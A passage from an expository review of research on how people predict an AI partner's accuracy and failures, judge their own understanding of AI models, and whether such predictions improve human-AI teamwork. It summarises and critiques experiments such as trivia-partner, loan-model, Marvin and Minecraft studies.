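where a is the partner's ability as the person sees it, and d is how difficult the person thinks the questions are for that partner. The function f turns the difference into a score, with some random variation. With a common choice of f, a partner whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right, or six out of 12. If ability is one unit higher, the expected score is about nine, and if it is one unit lower, about three. A partner therefore always has a higher expected score on an easier set, which is the natural guess in mathematical form. People never state a or d, so the researchers estimated them from many predicted scores.

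The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw both real scores. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so anyone who expected the AI to score higher was wrong.

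Most people expected more of the AI. Without feedback, they thought it would get 3.0 more questions right per set than they themselves did, compared with 0.8 more for a human partner. Participants who got feedback made most of their adjustments in the first four to six sets. After 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

The experiment took place in January 2023, and a current model would probably beat most people at trivia, so the same high expectations might be closer to the truth today. People's beliefs about the AI's strengths and weaknesses may be more lasting. They understood that a partner could be better at some topics than others, but they expected an AI's abilities to vary much less across topics than a person's. Even at the end, their estimates for each topic were too close to the AI's overall average. They saw only four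 scores for each topic and none of the partner's answers, so they had little to learn from.

Kelly and colleagues also tested whether people base their expectations of a partner on themselves. For human partners, the best explanation was that people assume the same questions are hard for both of them and adjust for a difference in ability. For AI partners, a slightly better explanation was that people judge the AI's ability, and how hard each question is for it, separately from how they judge themselves. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people still rely on how hard a task is for humans when they judge an AI, but less than when they judge a person.

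### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

A chatbot may correct a person's grammar and then plan their vacation, and it may be much better at one than the other. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how people's beliefs about an AI change as they move between such tasks. The 240 participants were real people, and only the AI was simulated.

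The AI's answers followed a script that made it right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning trips and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task in varying order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

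People carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a bias, arguing that a rational person would start again in an unrelated task. That seems too strict, because participants knew the same AI was doing all three tasks, and a model that is good at one thing is often good at others. The AI's accuracies on the three tasks were unrelated in this experiment, but participants had no way of knowing that.

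Within each task, the researchers compared people's estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical method for updating beliefs on new evidence. Here it says that an estimate should change by

(o − m) / (n₀ + t)

where o is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the current estimate, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including the latest. The number n₀ says how firmly the person held their starting belief, measured in answers. Suppose someone starts at 60 percent, with a belief worth nine answers. If the AI's first answer is right, the estimate should rise by (1 − 0.6)/10, or 4 points, and if it is wrong, the estimate should fall by 6. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far.

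To find n₀, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right or wrong. People changed their minds less than their replies implied they would. However, many replies made no sense. For example, some people said their estimate would fall after a right answer. The strictest analysis could therefore use only 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds, though looser analyses gave similar results. Errors in measuring n₀ would also make people look slower to learn than they were.

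Participants were more likely to hand a question to the AI if they thought it would be right, and less likely if they felt confident of answering it themselves. People who generally trusted automation began with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, and so did people who knew more about AI.

### Newer models and agentic chatbots

People also expect AI to choose much as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose when acting on someone's behalf. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. This resembles using one's own answer as the prediction, but these choices have no right answer, so people can't correct the mistake by learning more about the subject.

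Agentic chatbots take actions as well as answer questions, so people have more to predict. *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (Brachman, Kunde and colleagues, 2025) examines what users know and want to know about such a chatbot. The study had 24 participants from a large international technology company, according to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*, a 2025 article about the study. A group this size can reveal the kinds of things users misunderstand, but it is too small to measure how accurately people in general predict a chatbot's failures.

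A forecast for an agentic chatbot has to cover its actions as well as its final answer. Someone who asks one to book a trip might correctly expect it to find a good flight but not foresee that it will book the flight without checking with them first. Researchers could test this by showing people a request and asking them which actions the chatbot will take, which of those will fail, and where it will stop to ask for permission.

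Another option is to change the agent instead of the person. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) reports that people had conflicting ideas about a program that answers questions in conversation. When the researchers made the program adapt to each user's ideas, conversations were shorter and more successful. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest training language models to make fewer mistakes on questions people find easy and to decline more of the hard ones. People's natural guess would then be right more often.

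### Programs that forecast success

Two agents can be equally accurate but not equally predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 percent. One system's failures depend mainly on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is, so a passenger could learn when not to use them. Two of the others fail in ways that have no simple relation to fog or bends.

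Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built a program to forecast whether a language model will answer a given question correctly. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding other people's minds. A language model then rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle that asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it without her seeing might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

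The researchers ran 15 language models on these questions, up to OpenAI's o1, from 2024. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. This extends the a − d formula from one ability to many. A model can therefore be strong on hard reasoning and still fail an easy-looking question that needs a fact it lacks.

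The forecasting program learned from each model's record which ratings went with success. Its score was the probability that it would give a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy for every question. The program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new kinds of task and 0.75 on tests it had never seen. Its forecasts were also well calibrated on the familiar tasks.

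Assuming the usual bell curves, a score of 0.84 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4, and the first imaginary quiz player, whose d′ was 0.95, would score about 0.75. To compare the program with people, researchers would have to ask them to forecast the same questions. The program would have an advantage, because it learned from thousands of a model's past answers, far more than any user is likely to check. But the scales are in plain language, so users could also learn from them which kinds of question to be careful with.

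The program did noticeably worse on unfamiliar tests when forecasting models that reason step by step, and its scores for these models fell by 0.05 to 0.11. The researchers think this is partly because they had too few questions hard enough to make these models fail.

Asking the model itself where it will fail may not help much. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes research in which language models, including GPT-5, were barely better than chance at predicting which tasks they would fail. The models also tended to underestimate how difficult tasks were. A chatbot may therefore confidently tell a user that it can handle a question when it can't.

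## Do people know how good their own predictions are?

People who misjudge an AI partner can still protect themselves if they know their judgment is unreliable. A quiz player who half suspects the agent is weak on rivers can check its answers about them, while one who wrongly feels certain it is good on rivers won't bother.

Predicting an agent accurately, knowing how often those predictions are right, and being able to explain what one knows are separate abilities. One player might correctly predict 16 of the agent's next 20 answers, have no idea how, and estimate that only 10 were right. Another might describe the agent's weak spots accurately, yet get most of the individual predictions wrong and feel sure of every one.

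### Two players with the same score

Suppose Ana and Ben each predict ten of the quiz agent's answers and rate their confidence in each prediction from 0 to 100 percent. The ratings describe confidence in the prediction, not in the agent, so a player who is sure the agent will get a question wrong should give a high rating.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings for the 6 right predictions | 90, 80, 80, 70, 70, 60 | 90, 80, 70, 60, 40, 20 |
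| Ratings for the 4 wrong predictions | 70, 40, 20, 20 | 80, 70, 70, 20 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 60% |
| Area under the confidence curve | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Both players' average confidence matched how often they were right, and they used the same ten ratings. But Ana's confidence averaged 75 percent on her right predictions and 37.5 percent on her wrong ones, while Ben's averaged 60 percent on both. Ana therefore has much higher metacognitive sensitivity. If each of them double-checked the four predictions they were least sure of, Ana would find three of her four mistakes and Ben would find one.

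To get the figure in the last row, researchers pick a confidence level, such as 70 percent, and find the shares of right and wrong predictions that the person rated at least that high. For Ana, these shares are five out of six and one out of four. Each confidence level gives one point on a graph, with the share of wrong predictions on the horizontal axis and the share of right ones on the vertical axis. The points trace a curve, and the figure is the area under it, which lies between 0 and 1.

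The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana's six right and four wrong predictions make 24 pairs. The right prediction has the higher rating in 21 of them and ties in two, which gives 22/24, or 0.92. Ben gets 12/24, the average for someone who assigns ratings at random.

The area does not depend on how high the ratings are overall. If Ana added ten points to all of hers, her average would rise to 70 percent and she would be overconfident, but her area would stay at 0.92. Researchers therefore have to report calibration separately. They also need far more than ten predictions per person, because a random shuffle of Ana's ratings would match her score about once in 50 tries.

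Comparing people is harder when they differ in accuracy. A player who knows the agent well finds more questions clear-cut and can easily justify high confidence on them, so their area tends to be larger even if they are no better at judging themselves. The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to correct for this. The standard measure d′ describes how well a player's forecasts separate the agent's failures from its successes. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would have produced the player's confidence ratings if the player had perfect insight into their own forecasts. If a player's d′ is 0.95 but their meta-d′ is 0.57, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.6, which means that their confidence reflects only part of the knowledge behind their forecasts.

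The method needs many forecasts per person and suits questions with two possible answers, such as "right" or "wrong". It is harder to apply when people choose among 1,000 answers, as some of the Vicki workers did.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In many studies, researchers ask people how well they understand a system instead of how sure they are of each prediction. These ratings tend to be too high. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rate their understanding of everyday things lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

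*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of why some people are more prone to the illusion of explanatory depth than others, describes the original procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for movie plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

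People may therefore judge how well they know an agent's usual answers more accurately than how well they know the way it produces them. "It says 'Canberra'" is close to a fact, and a player can easily tell whether they know it. People have a much less clear idea of what a complete account of a neural network would include, so they have little to compare their own with.

The word "understand" is also ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Likewise, people who rate their understanding highly may mean that they have a good functional model, and they may be right. Their rating will fall when the researchers ask for a structural model.

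People who rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something have not necessarily found a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Two more experiments included people who explained nothing. In all three, trying to explain one thing lowered people's ratings for other things too. For example, people said they knew less about how snow forms after trying to explain a zipper.

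In Ana and Ben's terms, this is like taking ten points off every rating. It helps overconfident people, but it doesn't show them which of their beliefs to doubt. Meyers and colleagues also note that people often give lower ratings the second time just because they were asked again, so a comparison group matters.

### A loan model that seemed easy to understand

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of an AI model create the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on an invented lending website. A model used seven facts about each borrower and loan to estimate the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. It combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions.

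The explanations used Shapley values, which give each fact about a borrower a share of the difference between that borrower's estimated risk and the average risk, 32 percent. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by seven points. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, in which red marked facts that raised the estimated risk and blue marked facts that lowered it. They could load new requests or invent a borrower and see the model's estimate.

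Chromik and colleagues expected an illusion for two reasons. People might generalize from a few requests to others where the rule they had inferred did not hold. They might also mistake knowing which facts the model used for knowing how it combined them. This table makes the second mistake easy because it gives each fact its own number and doesn't show that the same fact can matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another.

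Forty people did the study on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it online without supervision. Only the online group first saw the model's estimates without explanations. Both groups rated their understanding on a seven-point scale. Level 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, level 4 that they understood which facts mattered more, and level 7 that they understood the exact effect of each fact and how the facts interacted.

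| Average self-rating, from 1 to 7 | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's estimates | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After five minutes with no explanation, online participants already felt that they roughly understood which facts mattered, and the explanations significantly raised their ratings of their understanding. Having to write a description significantly lowered the supervised group's ratings, but not the online group's. Supervised participants spent about 11 minutes on the description and online participants about seven, and Chromik and colleagues think that writing corrects people only if they put in the effort. One group also came from a university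 mailing list and the other from a website for paid studies, so supervision may not be the only reason for the difference.

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges, such as 0 to 20 percent, contained the model's estimate for one borrower. In the other two, they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest estimate. Supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

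Even the guessing baseline is too easy to beat. Two of the six borrowers had estimates between 0 and 20 percent, so someone who always chose that range and guessed the other two questions would also have averaged about 2.67. But participants did have a rough idea of which borrowers the model rated as risky, though they rarely knew the exact range. Their answers to the six borrower questions missed the right range by 1.07 steps on average in the supervised group and 1.22 online, while someone who always chose the same range would have missed by at least 1.5.

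Making predictions hardly changed how well people thought they understood the model, but after seeing their results, 45 percent of the supervised group and 67 percent of the online group lowered their ratings. Without feedback, wrong predictions feel much like right ones. Online participants who got five of the eight questions right still lowered their ratings, while supervised participants who got four or more right did not, so the online group had apparently expected higher scores.

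Some of them may have lowered their ratings too far. The summary they saw gave the number of requests they had predicted "like the AI", and a reply one range away counted as a miss. Three out of eight looks like a poor score, although it is better than guessing. The study can show that people's ratings were unstable, but not what rating a person with three right answers should have given.

Participants also rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. The online group was more confident on average than the supervised group, though it did slightly worse. Chromik and colleagues compare the groups' averages but do not report whether people were more confident in their right predictions than in their wrong ones. Eight questions are too few to determine this for any one person, since someone with three right and five wrong has only 15 pairs of right and wrong predictions to compare.

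### Better answers without more confidence

People can also do better without becoming more confident. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents to drive a car on a simulated highway or play Ms. Pac-Man, making several versions of each with different priorities. One driving agent, for example, earned eight points for speeding up, five for changing lanes, and one for keeping to the right.

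Participants saw a few moments of each agent's behavior. Half saw moments chosen at random from its record. The other half saw a summary made with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments when the agent's choice makes a large difference to its expected reward. Within each half, some people saw short videos, while others saw still pictures with reward bars like those in the tank study. After the researchers removed careless replies, the four groups had 127 people in total in the highway study and 159 in the Pac-Man study.

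Participants compared pairs of the agent's goals, such as speed and changing lanes, instead of predicting its moves. For each pair, they said which goal the agent prioritized, or that it gave both equal weight. They received a bonus for correct answers and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. The HIGHLIGHTS summaries did so only in Pac-Man, and adding them to the bars had no significant overall benefit. The summaries may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together, as in the two cases below.

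| Share who ranked the two goals correctly | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS | Random moments and bars | HIGHLIGHTS and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver that put speed above changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pac-Man that put ghosts above ordinary pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

No group did better on the Pac-Man agent than the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers. The maze has far more pills than ghosts, so even an agent that prefers ghosts spends much of its time eating pills. People who judged its priorities by what it did most often would have confidently chosen the wrong answer.

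The ratings mostly did not reflect these differences. In the highway study, people with reward bars gave better answers, but confidence and satisfaction were above the middle of the scale in all four groups and did not differ between them. In Pac-Man, people who saw random moments without bars had the worst answers and were the least satisfied, at 4.93 out of 7. The other three groups rated their satisfaction between 5.34 and 5.39, even though the two groups with bars answered more accurately than the group with HIGHLIGHTS videos.

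These are averages for groups that each saw only one kind of explanation, so people couldn't know how well they would have done with another kind. People with and without reward bars may both feel fairly sure, each by their own standards. Equal averages therefore don't show that individuals couldn't tell their good answers from their bad ones. Septon and colleagues collected a confidence rating for every answer, so they could test this better by calculating each group's area under the confidence curve.

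The accuracy results also need some caution, because the bars showed the agent's expected reward for each goal and the questions were about those same goals. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well. People who can read the agent's priorities off a chart can't necessarily predict the car's next move.

### Knowing more than one can say

Chromik and colleagues' supervised participants lowered their ratings after writing a description, taking their difficulty explaining the model as a sign that they did not know it. That inference is often reasonable, but people recognize faces and keep their balance on a bicycle without being able to say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. If some of what people know about an agent is tacit, they could be right to trust their predictions even when they cannot explain what they know.

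A famous 1967 experiment by the psychologist Arthur Reber appeared to show such learning in the laboratory. People memorized strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules. They could then tell new strings that followed the rules from strings that broke them, well above chance, but could not state the rules. Later researchers found that much of this success came from knowing which letters often appear next to each other. When they asked people about pairs of letters instead of rules, people could pick out many of the right pairs. The participants had knowledge they could report, but Reber had not asked about it.

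The same doubt applies to the roughly 100 people in the feed experiment who predicted the algorithm well but described it poorly. Someone guessing on 30 pairs would get at least 80 percent right about once in 1,400 attempts, so only about one of the 1,250 participants would have done so by chance. Nearly all of these 100 people must have known something that helped them predict.

At least some participants reported their own thinking accurately. The two who relied on the age of the posts could state their rule, which was wrong but happened to work. Others may have known more than they wrote, since the bonus depended on their predictions and gave them no reason to write a careful description.

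Researchers could separate these cases by giving each written description to someone who has never seen the algorithm and asking that person to use it to make the same predictions. If the second person does as well as the writer, the description contains what the writer knew. If the writer does clearly better, the description leaves out something the writer knew. Researchers could then ask the writer about specific cases, as with the pairs of letters, to see whether the writer can state the missing part when asked directly.

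In the tank study, explanations improved people's descriptions of the agent but not their predictions, which seems to be mostly a result of how the descriptions were scored. People earned credit for writing that the agent tried to maximize its score. That is true, but it fits any of the agent's four possible moves, so to predict the move they would also have to work out which target was worth the most points. Descriptions specific enough to choose between cases, such as full statements of the rule in the feed experiment, went with excellent predictions.

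A stated rule can be specific and still fail. Chromik and colleagues had six people think aloud while they explored the loan model. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but added that this did not make sense. The rule left out another fact, such as the borrower's gender, that also affected the estimate. Several participants looked for short rules they could remember, and struggled to tell whether an exception was a fluke or a sign that the rule was wrong. Some called the model illogical when it didn't follow a rule they had invented.

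### What feedback can teach

After the loan test, participants saw their own replies next to the model's estimates, along with the Shapley values for each borrower. In the supervised group, 85 percent agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, compared with 69 percent in the online group. One participant expected to understand the model much better if he could repeat the whole procedure. There was no second round, so the study cannot show whether people's predictions or confidence became more accurate.

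In the experiments by Kelly and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues, repeated feedback moved people's expectations of an AI in the right direction, but slowly and incompletely. These results concern how high people's expectations were, and they don't show whether feedback helps people pick out which predictions are likely to be wrong.

Other recent experiments measured confidence in ways that don't answer this question either. Schuff and colleagues asked people how predictable a program felt, and players of the picture game with GPT-5 rated how sure they were that their partner was a person or an AI.

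The kind of feedback probably matters. Telling Ben that six of his ten predictions were right would not help him, because his average confidence was already 60 percent. He would need to see which predictions were wrong and what they had in common. If three of his four mistakes were about rivers, for example, he could lower his confidence on river questions and raise it on the others. His average would stay the same, but his ratings would start to separate his right predictions from his wrong ones.

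Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, propose making this kind of self-knowledge a goal of training. In their framework, a person who makes decisions with an AI system needs three mental models: one of the subject itself, one of how the AI processes information, and one of how the person's own strengths and limits compare with the AI's, which they call complementarity awareness. In their example, an engineer's AI system reports a fault in a factory because the temperature dropped suddenly and then rose again. She recognizes the pattern as the effect of opening the windows in winter, and she knows her own judgment well enough to overrule the system.

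They propose performance feedback as the way to develop complementarity awareness. Individual feedback shows people which kinds of problem they handle well or badly, and comparative feedback sets their results beside the AI's. The quiz player would learn from this when to answer a question personally and when to leave it to the agent, but that isn't quite the same as knowing how well they can predict the agent. A player might know they are bad at geography and still be wrong about when the agent is bad at it too. Training would have to include feedback on predictions as well as on answers.

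Holstein and Satzger derived their proposals from existing theories and leave it to others to test them. They warn that feedback from a small or unrepresentative sample could create unwarranted confidence. This could easily happen with a test as short as the one on loans. Someone who is right 35 percent of the time in the long run will get at least five of eight predictions right in about one test in ten, and may then think they understand the model fairly well.

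An experiment on feedback would therefore need more predictions and a new test afterwards. Researchers could randomly assign people to get no feedback, only their total score, or their results sorted by type of question, then compare average confidence and the area under the confidence curve on new cases. A total score would probably be enough to correct general overconfidence. Sorted results should also increase the area if the agent's mistakes follow a pattern that people can recognize. Without such a pattern, people could learn little about which predictions to doubt.

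## Does predicting a partner well go with better teamwork?

Researchers test how well people predict an AI partner largely because they expect good predictors to make good teammates. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) says that a person with a perfect mental model of an AI system's reliability could reach the highest team performance. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) explains that people must decide when to accept an AI's output and when to override it, and that they use their mental models to do so. Someone who can foresee the AI's errors should therefore know when to step in.

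Some evidence links predicting a partner well to better teamwork. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with more accurate perceptions of an agent tended to do better with it, and the winners in Passcode had more accurate beliefs about WordBot than the losers. But a person can predict an agent well and still gain nothing from it.

### When foresight pays

The quiz player who flagged 20 of 100 questions caught 12 of the agent's 30 failures and raised eight false alarms. Suppose the player accepts the agent's answers to the other 80 questions, 62 of which are right, and answers the 20 flagged ones personally. The team's score is then 62 plus the number of flagged questions the player gets right. The agent would have gotten eight of those right, so flagging raises the team's score only if the player gets more than eight right.

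| What the player does with the 20 flagged questions | Right answers among the 20 | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the agent's answers anyway | 8 | 70 |
| Answers them, knowing the subject well | 16 | 78 |
| Answers them, with as many gaps as the agent | 8 | 70 |
| Answers them, knowing less than the agent | 5 | 67 |
| Looks them all up | 20 | 82 |

The team's score ranges from 67 to 82 across the rows, although the forecasts are the same in each. Even a player who flagged exactly the 30 failures would stay at 70 if they didn't know any of the answers and couldn't look them up. With an atlas, the same player would reach 100.

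Predicting an agent's mistakes also matters less when a person can tell right away whether its answer is correct. A geography teacher who sees the agent answer "Sydney" can correct the mistake without having predicted it. Predicting errors is most useful when checking is slow or expensive, or when the person can't recognize a wrong answer.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically. If a person combined their own evidence with the AI's perfectly, the team would be at least as accurate as either alone, and more accurate unless the AI's evidence already contained everything the person knew. Real people don't combine evidence perfectly. In a simulation, a rule that gave the AI the right amount of trust gained about 2.6 percentage points with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.

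### An agent whose mistakes follow a rule

The best-known experiment on error boundaries and teamwork is in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether objects of different shapes, colors and sizes passing along an assembly line were defective. A simulated AI called Marvin gave a recommendation for each object. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer.

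Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. If Marvin has a probability p of being right, accepting is worth

4p − 16(1 − p) cents

on average, which is above zero only when p is more than 80 percent. Suppose Marvin is right about exactly 80 percent of the objects. A worker who accepts everything will then break even, as will a worker who always presses the button. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin fails will earn 3.2 cents per object.

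The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so workers couldn't learn to do the task themselves. They could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as all small circles. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost money on small blue circles. After about 45 rounds, the worker had learned that color didn't matter and made no more mistakes. On average, workers came closer to the best possible earnings as they played.

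Bansal and colleagues then varied the error boundary. In the simple version, Marvin failed on objects with one combination of two features, such as red squares. In the complex version, it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares or small circles. Teams scored lower with the complex version. They also generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible rules to consider. But for a given number of visible features, scores rose when a single combination included more of them. The researchers attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

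In versions with a more random boundary, Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fit the rule. Workers still improved with practice, but more randomness made it harder for them to learn when to trust Marvin. In the hardest version, Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that fit the rule and 15 percent of those that didn't, and the share of workers who made the right choice stayed close to 50 percent throughout.

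This last result may not be entirely due to ignorance. When Marvin fails on 15 percent of the "safe" objects, accepting its advice on them earns only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it never fails on them. Even a worker who understood the rule perfectly would lose 16 cents on about one safe object in seven by accepting the advice, and might reasonably prefer the button.

Bansal and colleagues inferred workers' mental models of Marvin from their choices, without asking what they believed. As in Han and colleagues' translation study, those choices reflect caution as well as belief. The researchers could have separated the two by occasionally asking workers, before they chose, how likely Marvin was to be right.

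Predicting the agent's mistakes is also guaranteed to help in this game, because the button always gives the right answer, like the atlas in the quiz. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people learn simple, regular error boundaries more easily, and that this helps them when they have a reliable alternative to the agent. It is weaker evidence that this would help a doctor who suspects an AI's diagnosis is wrong but has no better one.

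### Should agents be more predictable?

If people can learn some error boundaries and not others, the most accurate agent may not make the best partner. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, members of the same group argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' study of language models points in the same direction, since GPT-4 had no advantage when mistakes carried a very high penalty.

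Updates raise a related problem. If a new version of the quiz agent is better on rivers but starts getting a few capitals wrong, a player who has stopped checking capitals won't notice those errors. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which an update like this made the AI more accurate but could lower the team's performance. They suggest measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

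People who understand an agent's failures can sometimes prevent them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study that planted failures in AIs that fought battles in a game. One AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant and keep the AI attacking. Better mental models went with better teamwork in this study. But as in the Marvin experiment, the failures followed a rule the researchers wrote, and a real agent's failures may not follow a rule.

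### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to real decisions. They showed people 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right on 75 percent of the pictures. It explained its judgments with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

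In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 other people made the judgment themselves without seeing the true fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation in turn, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

| Share of correct replies | Similar meals | Ingredients |
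|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI, all pictures | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding with the AI when it was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding with the AI when it was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference between the explanations. In the decision task, people corrected the AI's mistakes significantly more often when they saw similar meals. A designer who relied on the prediction task would have missed this difference.

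People's preferences also reversed. After the prediction task, 62 percent preferred the AI that showed similar meals. After the decision task, 63 percent preferred the one that listed ingredients, although they had caught fewer of its mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, because they have no other way to answer. When making a decision, they can accept the recommendation without reading the explanation, and they may be most tempted to skip it when it takes some thought. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

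These results show that a prediction task can be a poor way to choose between explanations. They don't show whether the people who predict best also decide best, because nobody did both tasks. The prediction task was also weak. Participants could see the true fat content, so anyone who always predicted the AI would be right would have scored about 75 percent, well above the 64 percent participants actually scored. The researchers paid $2 for the prediction task and $5 for the decision task, which may have affected how hard people tried. But they repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

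People also had little room to add anything in the decision task. Without the AI, they were right 46 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. With recommendations they reached 68 percent, and with explanations 74 percent. The AI alone was right 75 percent of the time, so on average people would have done as well by accepting everything it recommended.

### Building a house in Minecraft

Another problem is that studying an agent takes time away from the task when people work with it in real time. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, examined this with an agent that helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. The agent could collect materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. The agent chose its actions with small decision trees and switched trees as the house progressed.

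In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched three recordings of about ten minutes each. One showed no explanation, one showed a short phrase giving the agent's current status, and one showed the agent's decision tree. The researchers stopped each recording every two minutes for a SAGAT test, which included questions about what the agent would do next, what it would do if the situation were different, and what would have to change for it to do something more useful. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand the agent's current decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions.

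In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house alone, then built it three times with the agent, with a different kind of explanation each time. The researchers did not stop the game to ask questions, since interruptions might have affected the building. They divided the players into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices" based on how fast they had built alone.

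The novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not make them significantly faster. The experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the screen showed what the agent thought they were doing as well as what it planned to do. Even so, players overall rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation.

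So the explanation that improved predictions in the first experiment did not help anyone build faster in the second. Paleja and colleagues suspect that reading it took the experts more time than it saved, especially as they may already have had a good idea of what a helpful partner would do. If so, knowing what the tree shows may still be useful, even though reading it while building is distracting. Researchers could test this by letting players study the tree beforehand and then build without it.

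Different people took part in the two experiments, so the researchers couldn't check whether the players who predicted the agent best also built fastest. The groups in the second experiment were small, and the researchers decided to divide participants into experts and novices only after looking at the building times.

### Feeling understood in Hanabi

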